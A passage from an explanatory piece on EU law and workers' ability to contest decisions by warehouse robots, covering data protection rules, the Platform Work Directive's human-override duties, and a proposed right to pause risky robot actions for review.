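These rights apply even less to a robot that rejects good parts, sends a picker on a pointless route or stacks pallets that may topple in a lorry the next day. Workers can usually complain about such decisions, but no law in the table requires the employer to have someone check them before the robot carries on.

EU data protection law comes a little closer, because it lets people contest some decisions that software makes about them without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A dismissal would qualify, but a single instruction on a picker's screen almost certainly would not. The rule covers only decisions about people, so it does not help a worker who disagrees with where a robot puts a box.

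The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets a stronger rule for companies such as food-delivery apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The companies must have people with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline these people for doing this job. Platform workers can also ask the company to explain certain decisions and have a person review them. An ordinary warehouse employee has no equivalent right, even if similar software chooses their next task.

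Employers would have good reasons to resist a general right to contest every robot decision. Robots in a warehouse make thousands of decisions in a shift, and a formal review of each disputed route would cost more than most of the mistakes. Two workers could also demand opposite corrections. A narrower right would avoid most of these problems. If a decision could cause serious harm or could not be reversed, a worker acting in good faith could pause the action until someone with authority had reviewed it, without being punished if the robot proved to be right. If a site had ten such pauses a week and each lasted five minutes, they would take 50 minutes in total.
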